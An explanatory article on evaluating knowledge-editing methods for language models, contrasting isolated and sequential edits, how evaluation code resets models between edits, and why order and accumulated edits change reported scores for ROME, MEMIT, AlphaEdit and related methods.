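# Isolated and sequential edits in the evaluation of knowledge editing, and why models are reset between edits

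## Editing a fact in a language model, and three ways to apply many edits

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes a trained language model's output about a chosen fact without retraining the model. A language model learns many facts while being trained to predict the next word of a text, and it stores them in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others become outdated. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rate "Theresa May" above "Boris Johnson" as the name of the British prime minister. Retraining would fix the error, but *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training one LLaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost more than $2.4 million.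 Editing a small model can take a couple of seconds.

People who edit a model usually need to correct more than one fact, so they need to know how well a method works over many edits. Some researchers edit one fact, score the result and restore the original model before the next edit. Others keep editing the same model. A method can do very well on the first test and fail the second badly.

### What an edit is

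In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the example of a GPT model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". After the edit, the model completes it with "Paris".

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o). The subject s is the Space Needle, the relation r is "is located in the city of", and the object o is Seattle. An edit swaps the object for a new one, o*, which here is Paris:

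(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

The new object is a good test because it is false. No training text should have taught the model that the Space Needle is in Paris, so if the model now gives that answer, the edit caused it.

A triple covers a fact in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" counts as a separate association from "The Space Needle is in Seattle", and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) excludes lists of edits that give the same subject and relation two different objects, so it does not test facts that change twice.

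### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Most editing methods target one part of the model. A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

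Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that the feed-forward part works rather like a lookup table. The first of its two weight matrices holds keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the text so far. The second holds one value vector per key, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, weighted by how strongly each key responded. To check that the keys respond to patterns, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases that end in a time range.

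A typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual values' predictions, so viewing the layer as a lookup doesn't imply that each fact has its own key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the lookup view as "one interpretation" of the layer.

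Editing methods use a coarser version of the idea. Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix as a memory that takes in one vector, the key, and returns another, the value. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Space Needle". It shifts a little with the preceding text, so they average it over short random lead-ins. To find the new value, they adjust the layer's output at that token until the model answers "Paris". The edit is a small change to the matrix that makes it return the new value when given the key. In the editing literature, "key" and "value" usually have this second meaning.

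### Families of editing methods

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, sort the methods into four groups.

The obvious way to edit a fact is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new fact. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. Constrained versions limit how far any weight can move.

Learned editors use a helper model trained in advance. In MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, the helper is a set of small networks trained on sample edits. For a new fact, these networks take the gradient (the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights) and turn it into a more targeted change.

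Locate-then-edit methods start by finding which layers matter for recalling facts. Meng and colleagues did this with a procedure they call causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored internal states from a clean run to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. Their method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one such layer to insert one fact. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and can insert thousands of facts at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), both methods have the same objective, to preserve old associations while storing new ones. ROME requires the new key to return its value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes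 the squared error, and this looser constraint lets it solve for a whole batch at once.

The last group of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits separately. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, keeps a codebook at one layer. Each entry pairs a stored activation with a replacement output and a radius. An input whose activation falls within that radius gets the replacement, and other inputs pass through the model as before. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer and edits only the copy. A routing rule sends queries that resemble an earlier edit to the copy and all others to the original.

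Researchers still use these methods. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied MEMIT and two later locate-then-edit methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, to models that produce images as well as text.

### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Nearly every paper reports three scores, under a confusing variety of names. For the Space Needle edit, the test prompts could look like this:

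| Score | Other names | Prompt after the edit | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | reliability, success rate | The Space Needle is located in the city of | Paris |
| Generalization | paraphrase score | Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Locality | specificity, neighborhood score | Pike Place Market is located in the city of | Seattle |

Each score means little without the other two. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about a city would score perfectly on efficacy and generalization but would fail on locality. Meng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on one false fact at a time. Efficacy reached 100%, but locality fell from 78.1% in the unedited model to 40.4%. Constrained fine-tuning kept locality at 70.3% but scored only 48.7% on generalization, which is tested with rephrased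 prompts. ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalization and 75.4% on locality.

Those figures come from a lenient test, which an edit passes if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if it would actually say something else. Other papers compare the model's words with the target answer, often while feeding it the correct earlier words of that answer. Yang and colleagues compared this practice with a more realistic one, in which the model wrote its own full answer and a second language model judged it. For edits made one at a time to the original model, average efficacy across six editing methods and three models dropped from 0.956 to 0.438 on zsRE, a standard dataset. Efficacy fell less for ROME than for most methods, with a refined version going from 0.996 to 0.820 on Llama-3-8B.

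Locality is the hardest of the three to define. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as before, right or wrong. Many tests instead compare the edited model's answer with the dataset's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from zsRE and found that its answers agreed with the dataset only about 33% of the time. On the remaining questions, the test checks for knowledge that the model lacked before the edit.

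The probability rule has the opposite weakness, because a model passes as long as it gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris" for Pike Place Market, however much its other answers have changed. Liu and colleagues prefer to compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which is close to how Mitchell and colleagues defined locality in 2021. This seems the better definition, though most published scores don't use it.

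### The two common datasets

zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began as a question-answering dataset, and editing researchers adapted it. A typical record asks what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service, and gives the true answer, 1958. It adds a rephrased question and an unrelated one, about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. Because the facts are true, a model may know them already. Tang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could answer about 22% of the zsRE questions with no edit at all, and DeepSeek's chat model about 52%. A correct answer after the edit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

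CounterFact, built by Meng and colleagues, avoids this by using false facts. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true object with a wrong one of the same kind. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two paraphrases and ten neighborhood prompts about other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. The neighborhood prompts cover similar organizations because an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes to subjects that resemble the edited one.

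The choice of dataset can hide damage from editing. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered its locality score only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but roughly halved it on CounterFact.

### Isolated, sequential and batch editing

θ₀ denotes the weights of the base model, before any edit, and k₁, k₂, …, kₙ denote the facts to insert. Each k is a whole request, such as "Space Needle, city, Paris", and is unrelated to the key vectors above. The editing method is a function F that takes a model and one or more requests and returns an edited model. For a method like GRACE, θ must also include the codebook.

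- Isolated editing: θ′ᵢ = F(θ₀, kᵢ)
- Sequential editing: θₜ = F(θₜ₋₁, kₜ)
- Batch editing: θ′ = F(θ₀, {k₁, …, kₙ})

Suppose edit k₁ changes the Space Needle's location to Paris and edit k₂ changes Gazi University's to Glasgow. Isolated editing produces two separate models, and the one that places the university in Glasgow still places the Space Needle in Seattle. In sequential editing, the second edit starts from a model that already answers "Paris", and the final model should give both new answers. A batch-edited model should also give both, but the method receives both requests before changing the model and can search for a single update that satisfies them.

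Hartvigsen and colleagues call sequential editing "lifelong editing" and have in mind hundreds to thousands of edits in a row. A hybrid method, sequential batch editing, applies one batch of edits after another to the same model.

The three formulas are equivalent for a single fact, but their results diverge quickly as more facts are added. Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert facts from zsRE into Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, both one by one and as a batch. With one fact, efficacy was 0.84 either way. After 100 facts, it was 0.02 for one-by-one insertion and 0.76 for the batch. After 1,000 facts, it was 0.04 and 0.69, respectively.

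That comparison is cleaner than the better-known one in the original MEMIT paper, where Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy and ROME 21.0%, but MEMIT made the edits in a batch and ROME made them in sequence, so the gap reflects how the edits were applied as well as the method. Even plain fine-tuning beat ROME, with 69.6%, and Meng and colleagues guess that this is because fine-tuning applied its objective only once.

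### What "single edit" can mean

The phrase "single edit" can mislead readers because similar wording describes both isolated and sequential edits. Yang and colleagues use it for isolated tests, in which every edit starts from the original model, and Tang and colleagues use "single editing" in the same way. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, define sequential editing as the continuous editing of "a single piece of knowledge", meaning one fact per step. Similarly, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) uses MEMIT to edit "one fact at a time", but the edits, drawn from a sample of 2,000 CounterFact records, accumulate in the same copy of GPT-J.

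Edits are sequential if the second starts from θ₁ and isolated if it starts from θ₀, regardless of how many facts each step changes. Which one a paper used is often unclear from its abstract. A score "after 1,000 edits" normally describes one model with all 1,000 edits, while an average "over 1,000 records" may well describe 1,000 models with one edit each.

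## How a one-at-a-time test restores the model

An isolated test has to restore the model to its original weights, θ₀, after every edit, perhaps ten thousand times in one run. The code for this loop is short, but most mistakes in it produce no error message.

```
model  = load(checkpoint)
stamp  = checksum(model.weights)
before = answers(model, all test prompts)

for fact in facts:
    saved = copy(weights the edit will change)
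    apply_edit(model, fact)
    after = answers(model, prompts for this fact)
    save_score(fact, before, after)

    put saved back into the model
    clear edit memories, adapters and caches
    check that checksum(model.weights) == stamp
```

For the Space Needle edit, the script first records the base model's answers, including "Seattle" for Pike Place Market. It applies the edit, asks the questions again and saves the score. Then it restores the original weights before the next edit, which is about Gazi University.

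This script records the base answers once, before any edit. Recording them again before each edit would hide a failed restore. If the Paris edit were still in the weights, the "before" answers for Gazi University would also come from an edited model. Any damage from the first edit would then affect both the "before" and "after" answers, so comparing them would not reveal it.

The code that Meng and colleagues released with their method, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* (2022), follows the same pattern. Anyone who adds a new method to it must write a function that returns the edited model and the original value of every weight the edit changed. The program saves one result file per fact. *Editing Models Using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) Technique*, a tutorial based on this code, restores the model with a few lines that copy each saved weight back by name.

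The tutorial's script runs those lines just before the next edit. If it finds no saved weights, it prints a notice and edits the model anyway. That is sensible for the first edit, when there is nothing to restore, but in a long run it would also let the test continue after the saved weights had gone missing.

### Copying back, reloading or discarding

Copying back only the changed weights takes little memory and time when a method changes few of them. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changes one matrix of 6,400 by 1,600 numbers, or about 10 million weights. At four bytes per weight, the saved copy takes 41 MB, compared with roughly 6 GB for the whole model. MEMIT changes six larger matrices in GPT-J, about 400 million weights, so its saved copy takes 1.6 GB. Copying either set back takes well under a second. If the method also changes a weight that wasn't saved, that change remains after the reset. For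 fine-tuning that updates every layer, the saved copy is as large as the model.

Reloading the whole checkpoint from disk needs no list and no second copy in memory, but it is slow. EasyEdit is a toolkit for running editing methods, and its developers say an edit takes around five seconds, so 10,000 edits take about 14 hours. If each reload took 30 seconds, reloading would add 83 hours. Keeping a spare copy of the model on the graphics processor avoids the wait but uses a lot of memory. ROME already needs 31 GB to edit Llama-2-7B in EasyEdit, and a spare copy at four bytes per weight would add about 27 GB.

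Some methods train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the frozen originals. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the best-known kind. Discarding the adapter resets the model, which takes almost no time and leaves the base weights unchanged. This doesn't work if someone has merged the adapter into the base weights, as people sometimes do to speed up the model. The original weights then have to come from a saved copy or the checkpoint.

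ROME's change to the matrix is the product of two vectors, so 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it in GPT-2 XL. A script could also add this update, score the edit and then subtract it, but rounding can prevent the weights from returning to their exact original values. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, a weight is 0.123 and the update adds 4.56. The sum is 4.683, which the machine stores as 4.68. Subtracting 4.56 gives 0.12, so the weight has lost its last digit.

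Real formats keep more digits, about seven for 32-bit numbers, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three. Each error is small, but the next edit starts from the slightly wrong weight, and nothing corrects the errors, so they can build up over thousands of edits. Copying back the saved values avoids this because it restores every bit.

### What survives outside the weights

Restoring the weights is enough to reset a model after a ROME edit, but other methods keep information elsewhere, and a reset has to clear that too. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested two methods that leave the base model unchanged. SERAC stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide which inputs to send to a second model. IKE puts examples of the new fact into the prompt.

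| What can survive | Where | Effect on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook entries | GRACE | Inputs close to an earlier edit still get its answer |
| Edited copy of a matrix, and its routing rule | WISE | Queries that resemble an earlier edit still go to the copy |
| Memory of edits | SERAC | The classifier can still match an input to an old edit |
| Examples in the prompt | IKE | The model still reads the earlier new facts |
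| Running sum over keys | AlphaEdit | The method computes the next update as if earlier edits were still in place |
| Optimizer state, such as momentum | Fine-tuning | The last edit's gradients influence the next update |
| Stored attention results for a prompt | Any method, if the script reuses them | An answer depends partly on weights from the previous edit |

Leftover codebook entries are easy to miss because most of them have no effect on most prompts. An entry for the Space Needle doesn't affect a question about Gazi University. It affects a later record only if one of that record's prompts is close enough to fall within the entry's radius, so leftover entries may barely change an average over thousands of records.

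AlphaEdit's running sum is harder to catch. After each edit, the method adds the products of that edit's key vectors to a matrix

C = κ₁κ₁ᵀ + κ₂κ₂ᵀ + …

where each κ is a key, and it uses C to keep later updates from disturbing earlier edits. A sequence needs something of this kind: *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) attributes stability in sequential editing to properly accounting for the constraints that earlier edits impose. In an isolated test, C has to return to zero each time. Suppose the script restores the weights and forgets C. The weights now match the base model bit for bit, the checksum passes, and the model answers every prompt as it did before the edit. Only the next update is different. By the thousandth fact, AlphaEdit is protecting 999 edits that no longer exist.

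If m stands for everything a method stores outside the weights, the intended test and the careless one are:

- Isolated: F(θ₀, m₀, kᵢ)
- Careless reset: F(θ₀, mᵢ₋₁, kᵢ)

A test that restores the original weights before each edit but keeps other state from earlier edits is partly sequential. Its score doesn't measure isolated editing, because some history carries over, or sequential editing, because the earlier weight changes are removed.

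A better check is to repeat the first edit at the end of the run with the same random seed. If the reset works, the edited weights should match those from the first time, apart from any small differences that the hardware introduces. Another check is to shuffle the facts. In an isolated test, a fact's score shouldn't depend on its place in the list, so a steady rise or fall in scores over a shuffled run suggests that something is accumulating from edit to edit.

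Clearing everything would be wasteful, because some stored material belongs to the base model. ROME uses statistics about typical keys, gathered from Wikipedia text. In the tutorial, the first edit took about 70 minutes, mostly because of a download of about 20 GB, and later edits were faster. These statistics can stay, as can MEND's trained helper networks. The model generates ROME's random lead-ins the first time the code needs them, so they can stay too if the script generates them before any edit is in place.

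Removing one edit from the middle of a sequence differs from a reset because the other edits have to remain. EasyEdit supports this only for GRACE, and by default it identifies the edit to remove by its new answer. That looks fragile if two edits have the same new answer, such as "Paris".

### EasyEdit's sequential_edit switch

Researchers who use a toolkit may never see the reset. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a common framework for many editing methods, and in its current version the `sequential_edit` argument controls whether the model returns to its original state.

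With `sequential_edit=False`, EasyEdit reloads the original weights after each edit, or discards the adapter if the method is LoRA. With `sequential_edit=True`, it keeps editing the same model and scores the edits after applying all of them. The example call in the EasyEdit repository, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, sets the switch to `False`, with a comment that `True` starts continuous editing.

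The switch therefore changes both the model that each edit starts from and when the scoring happens. A lower score with `True` could mean that later edits failed when EasyEdit applied them, or that earlier edits worked at first and were then lost. Telling these apart requires extra scoring immediately after each edit.

An apparently older form of the switch worked the other way round. EasyEdit's *Editor* reference describes an argument called `keep_original_weight`, for which `True` meant isolated editing and `False` meant sequential editing. The default was `False`, so anyone who left it out got sequential edits. The old function also accepted any extra named argument, so a user who followed the newer instructions with an older copy of the toolkit could pass `sequential_edit=False`, get no error and still get sequential edits.

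EasyEdit's *ROME* reference shows that the toolkit's ROME function can copy the original model before an edit, but doesn't do so by default. Without a copy, the edit changes the model in place. If a script has a variable called `base_model` for the original, that variable now refers to the edited model, so comparing `base_model` with the edited model compares the model with itself.

### How the practice spread, and what recent papers report

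One-at-a-time testing suited the first learned editors. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a network to predict the weight change that a new fact requires. Like MEND's helper networks, it learned from many sample edits to one fixed model, so testing both methods on separate edits to that model matched their training.

ROME needs no trained helper, but its evaluation code made the same practice convenient for others. Researchers who wanted to compare a new method with ROME on CounterFact could add it to the existing program, which required the saved weights needed for a reset. Many evaluations in the following years scored the model after each single edit, probably both for convenience and by deliberate choice.

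Some papers still don't state which procedure they used. Ripa and Davies, for example, edited moral judgments instead of facts, such as changing what "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". They ran more than 1,200 of these edits through EasyEdit with "its default settings", but they don't describe a reset or give the value of the switch. They did the research in 2024, and what EasyEdit's default does depends on which version of the interface they had.

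Ripa and Davies probably tested each edit in isolation. They call their main tests "single-edit experiments" and contrast them with a separate test in which MEMIT applied up to 300 edits at once. The scores are consistent with isolated edits but don't prove that they were used. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the probability of the original judgment on neighboring prompts changed by only 0.0004 on average, less than hundreds of accumulated edits would probably cause. But if the model gave those judgments very little probability before editing, the change would be tiny whether or not the edits accumulated.

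In their 2026 study of image-producing models, Gao and colleagues write that they made their edits "in a sequential editing setting", so readers can tell that earlier edits stayed in the model.

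## Why the model is restored: what an isolated score measures

Resetting the model between edits makes the evaluation a controlled comparison. Every edit starts from the same weights, so any change in the model's answers comes from that edit. Without a reset, the score also includes damage from earlier edits and depends on which edits those were.

Suppose the Gazi University edit comes 500th in a sequence. The base model passes eight of this record's ten neighborhood prompts, which ask about other organizations in Ankara. After 499 edits to other facts it passes six, and after the Gazi University edit it passes five. Comparing this result with the base model would make the edit appear responsible for three lost answers, although two were lost before it.

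If N(θ) is the number of these prompts that a model with weights θ passes, the total change splits into two parts:

N(θ₅₀₀) − N(θ₀) = [N(θ₅₀₀) − N(θ₄₉₉)] + [N(θ₄₉₉) − N(θ₀)]

−3 = −1 (this edit) − 2 (earlier edits)

In an isolated test the edit starts from θ₀, so there are no earlier edits to subtract.

A researcher could instead score the model just before and just after each edit in the sequence. In the example, that gives the right answer of one lost prompt, but only for a model that already contains 499 other edits. The same request might have cost the base model nothing, or three answers. With ROME, the request wouldn't even produce the same update, because the change to the matrix W is proportional to

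v − Wκ

where κ is the key for "Gazi University" and v is the value that makes the model answer "Glasgow". Wκ is what the matrix returns at the moment of the edit, and earlier edits may have altered it.

Gao and colleagues give the same reason for testing one edit at a time, that it makes results easy to attribute, though they add that it doesn't reflect how people update deployed models.

### ROME's 2.7-point fall in locality

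Meng and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL's locality score, averaged over 7,500 CounterFact records, was 78.1% before a ROME edit and 75.4% after. The 95% confidence intervals, ±0.6 and ±0.7 points, don't overlap.

The score before editing matters as much as the reset. The unedited model already failed on 21.9% of the prompts, so a reader who saw only the 75.4% score might wrongly blame ROME for all of the nearly 25% that failed after editing. Under stricter tests, an unedited model can fail far more often. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions that it could answer correctly, and its answers matched the dataset's exact wording only about 0.5% of the time.

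Each record has ten neighborhood prompts, so a fall of 2.7 points means a loss of about 0.27 correct answers per edit, or roughly one for every four edits. This is a net figure, since an edit can also turn a failing prompt into a passing one. It is also an average that quite different patterns could produce. The score would also have been 75.4% if about 260 of the 7,500 edits had wiped out every correct neighborhood answer and the rest had done no harm. Some single edits do break a model, so this possibility is worth checking.

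The pass rate also understates how much ROME weakened neighboring facts. The average margin between the true answer's probability and the false one's fell by about a sixth, from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

If the edits had accumulated, 75.4% would describe a single model that held 7,500 false facts and had lost 2.7 points in total, less than 0.0004 points per edit. ROME performs far worse than that when its edits accumulate. Meng and colleagues tested this in GPT-J for their MEMIT paper. ROME performed well up to 10 CounterFact edits but was degrading by 32, and after 10,000, locality had fallen from 83.5% to 50.2%.

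A score of 50.2% is about what a model would get by picking between the two answers at random, so it doesn't mean that the model had kept half of its neighboring facts. Efficacy and generalization also ended up at about 50%, which is chance level on those tests too.

Multiplying the isolated figure by the number of edits wouldn't have predicted this. The 2.7 points come from ten prompts close to each edited subject, scored right after that edit, so they don't measure how the Space Needle edit affects questions about Ankara.

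### Thousands of trials, or one run

Isolated edits are separate trials of one base model. The Space Needle edit can't affect the score for Gazi University, so a researcher can average the scores and compute a standard confidence interval. The interval should shrink with the square root of the number of records tested, and ROME's results roughly fit this, with intervals of ±1.2 points for 2,000 records on GPT-J and ±0.7 for 7,500 on GPT-2 XL.

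The trials aren't perfectly independent, because records share test prompts. CounterFact has 21,919 records with ten neighborhood prompts each, but only 82,650 of those prompts are distinct, so each appears in between two and three records on average. A prompt that the base model tends to get wrong will lower several scores. This is a minor problem compared with the dependence between edits made in sequence.

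A thousand edits in one sequence all go into one model. If an early edit damages it, hundreds of later scores may fall together. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n scores have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 1,000 edits and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. Lengthening the sequence barely helps, since the result can never rise above 1/ρ, which here is also ten. The researcher has to run more sequences, each starting from the base model, with the edits in a different order or with different edits.

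The order alone can decide whether a method appears to work. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, report overall scores for different edit orders:

| Method | Edits | Scores in three orders |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.76, 82.77, 54.70 |
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.87, 84.88, 51.52 |

The method appears to fail in the last order but to work in each of the others, so someone testing only one order would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they ran.

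Other results vary much less. *FisherEdit* (2026), which proposes a method of the same name, reports three shuffled runs per method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit's generalization averaged 90.17% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, and FisherEdit's averaged 92.68% with a standard deviation of 0.70 points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the test uses six numbers, three per method, however many edits each run contained. The paper's main results still come from single runs in the dataset's own order. Order may matter most near the point where a method breaks down, because one order can push the model past that point while another doesn't.

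MEMIT and AlphaEdit are deterministic, so repeating a run with the same edits in the same order gives the same result, which can make it look reproducible even if it depends on the order. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, avoided this by reordering the same 1,000 edits for each run. The study measured how much worse a model became at judging when to believe a retrieved document. For one LoRA setting on Mistral-7B, error increased by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending only on the order. All three increases were more than ten times the largest increase from random changes to the weights, so Anand treats the harm as real but declines to give an average size for it. On Qwen2.5-7B, two orders of MEMIT edits gave nearly equal increases, 0.102 and 0.107.

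Changing the order of the edits isn't enough if the choice of facts also affects the score. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compares sequences in which the first and last edits share a subject with sequences in which they don't. It runs each setup 30 times on different facts, and the first edit scores much lower when the last one has the same subject. A sample with many repeated subjects is therefore a harder test than one with none.

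In a sequential study, the reset belongs before each sequence of edits, as in *MuEdit* (2026), which deals with edits from several kinds of task. It uses 50 random orders of seven tasks, starting each order from the same pretrained checkpoint and not restoring the weights between tasks. Fifty orders is a lot for this field, though seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders.

### When one edit changes another edit's test

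In a sequence, one edit can also invalidate the questions that test another. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and one of the prompts for Gazi University asks for the location of the Turkish Historical Society. If a later edit successfully changes that location to Rome, the model answers "Rome". The test's expected answer is still "Ankara", so the Gazi University edit is marked as a locality failure even though both edits worked as intended.

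The more lenient test, which compares the probabilities of "Ankara" and "Glasgow", doesn't solve this. After the later edit, both answers should be unlikely, so which one is more likely is weak evidence about the Gazi University edit.

Edits can also contradict each other. If one edit changes an answer to "Paris" and a later one changes the same answer to "Rome", the second can succeed only by replacing the first, so it would be a mistake to count that loss as forgetting. Meng and colleagues filtered out such contradictions before their long runs, but this kind of filter doesn't stop an edited subject from appearing in another record's neighborhood prompts.

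None of this can happen in an isolated test, because the other edit isn't in the model. A sequential test has to prevent it when choosing the edits. Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SAKE*, did this for models that take in sound as well as text. Their edits change what a model hears, for example so that it identifies a frog's call as a dog's. They built ten sequences of ten edits under two rules:

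- Every original label and every new label appears only once in a sequence. If one edit turns "frog" into "dog", no other edit in that sequence can involve either animal.
- The audio questions that check an edit's locality must be unrelated to the original labels of all ten edits. A frog's call can't serve as a locality check for any edit in that sequence.

Yang, Piao and colleagues also had to compare edits of different ages fairly. They define the gap as the number of editing steps between applying an edit and testing it. In a sequence of ten, the first edit can be tested at gaps of up to nine but the last only at a gap of zero, so large gaps would have few scores. They therefore score only the first five edits, at gaps of up to five, which gives 50 edits at every gap across ten sequences.

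The rules restrict what a sequence can contain. Speaker gender has only two labels in the benchmark, and one gender edit uses both, so a sequence can't include a second. The sequences also can't test how a method handles a fact that changes twice, which real updates will sometimes require. These restrictions seem reasonable, since they allow a failed answer to count as a failure of the method.

Anand tested only facts whose subjects appear in none of the 1,000 edits. A stricter test also excluded facts that shared a relation with any edit. For the same LoRA setting on Qwen2.5-7B, error rose by 0.107 in the main test and 0.118 in the stricter one, so shared relations don't explain the harm.

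### Comparing layers, facts and methods

Meng and colleagues say they intend ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge rather than as a practical method for large-scale training, and an isolated test suits that purpose. Their causal tracing had pointed to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. To check this, they applied ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization peaked at the 18th layer.

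Without resets, this sweep would have been close to meaningless. If the researchers had worked upward through the layers, the score for layer 18 would have reflected damage from edits at all the layers below it. The model might also have already been giving the new answer before the edit at layer 18.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked the same question about individual facts. If tracing places a fact in a certain layer, is that the best layer to edit? They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured ROME's success at nine layers, which makes 5,868 combinations of fact and layer. Their main score is the rise in the new answer's probability, p, as a share of the largest possible rise:

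(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.99, it scores 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If nobody restores the model before editing the next layer, the "before" probability is already 0.99, so a rise to 0.995 scores 0.5 and a fall to 0.98 scores −1, although both edits barely change the probability. The score is only useful if each edit starts from a model that doesn't yet give the new answer.

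Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer (correlation of −0.13).

The 94.7% probably reflects in large part the gap between the last layer and the others, because ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer tested. But tracing explained only about 2% of the variation that the choice of layer left over, so the conclusion that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a given fact still holds. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, and the match they saw disappears when the comparison is made fact by fact.

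Resets also help when comparing methods. In a sequence of edits, two methods start from the same model only for the first edit. After that, the more harmful method edits a more damaged model, so a small difference between the methods can grow.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues used isolated edits to rule out an awkward explanation for their own results. Their technique, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales each new value vector to a length typical of the unedited model, and methods that use it survive much longer sequences. It might have achieved this by making every edit weaker. They tested 1,000 CounterFact facts on Llama-3-8B, each from the base model, and combined efficacy, generalization and locality into one score:

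| Facts | Method | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | MEMIT | 88.46 | 89.16 |
| All 1,000 | AlphaEdit | 88.03 | 89.36 |
| The quarter that scaling shrinks most | MEMIT | 92.98 | 91.81 |
| The quarter that scaling shrinks most | AlphaEdit | 91.03 | 91.27 |

The scaling lowers MEMIT's score by about one point on the facts it affects most, and the other scores rise slightly. A long sequence of edits would probably not have shown such a small loss, because the benefit of a less damaged model would have been much larger.

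### The score describes an edit to an unedited model

Strictly speaking, an isolated average describes the first edit to a particular base model. Testing 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL gives a precise figure for that model, but not for others. ROME lowered locality by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and by 4.1 points on GPT-J.

If edits didn't affect one another, an isolated score would also apply to the second edit or the five-hundredth. Each fact would produce the same change to the weights whatever came before it, and the changes would add up to the same final model in any order. AlphaEdit scored 82.77 with one order of edits and 54.70 with another, which is strong evidence that edits do affect one another.

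## How one edit disturbs another

For ROME, the update formula shows how edits come to affect one another, and two edits are enough to demonstrate it.

### ROME's update formula

To insert a fact, ROME adds the following matrix to the weights of one layer:

Δ = (v − Wκ)(C⁻¹κ)ᵀ / (κᵀC⁻¹κ)

- W is the second matrix of the edited feed-forward layer, as it stands just before the edit.
- κ is the key for the subject, which Meng and colleagues average over 50 random lead-ins.
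- v is the value that the matrix should return for that key. ROME searches for a v that makes the new object likely, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The penalty helps the model keep treating the subject as the same kind of thing.
- C describes which keys are common in ordinary text. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia. ROME's C stays fixed, unlike AlphaEdit's running sum over edited keys.

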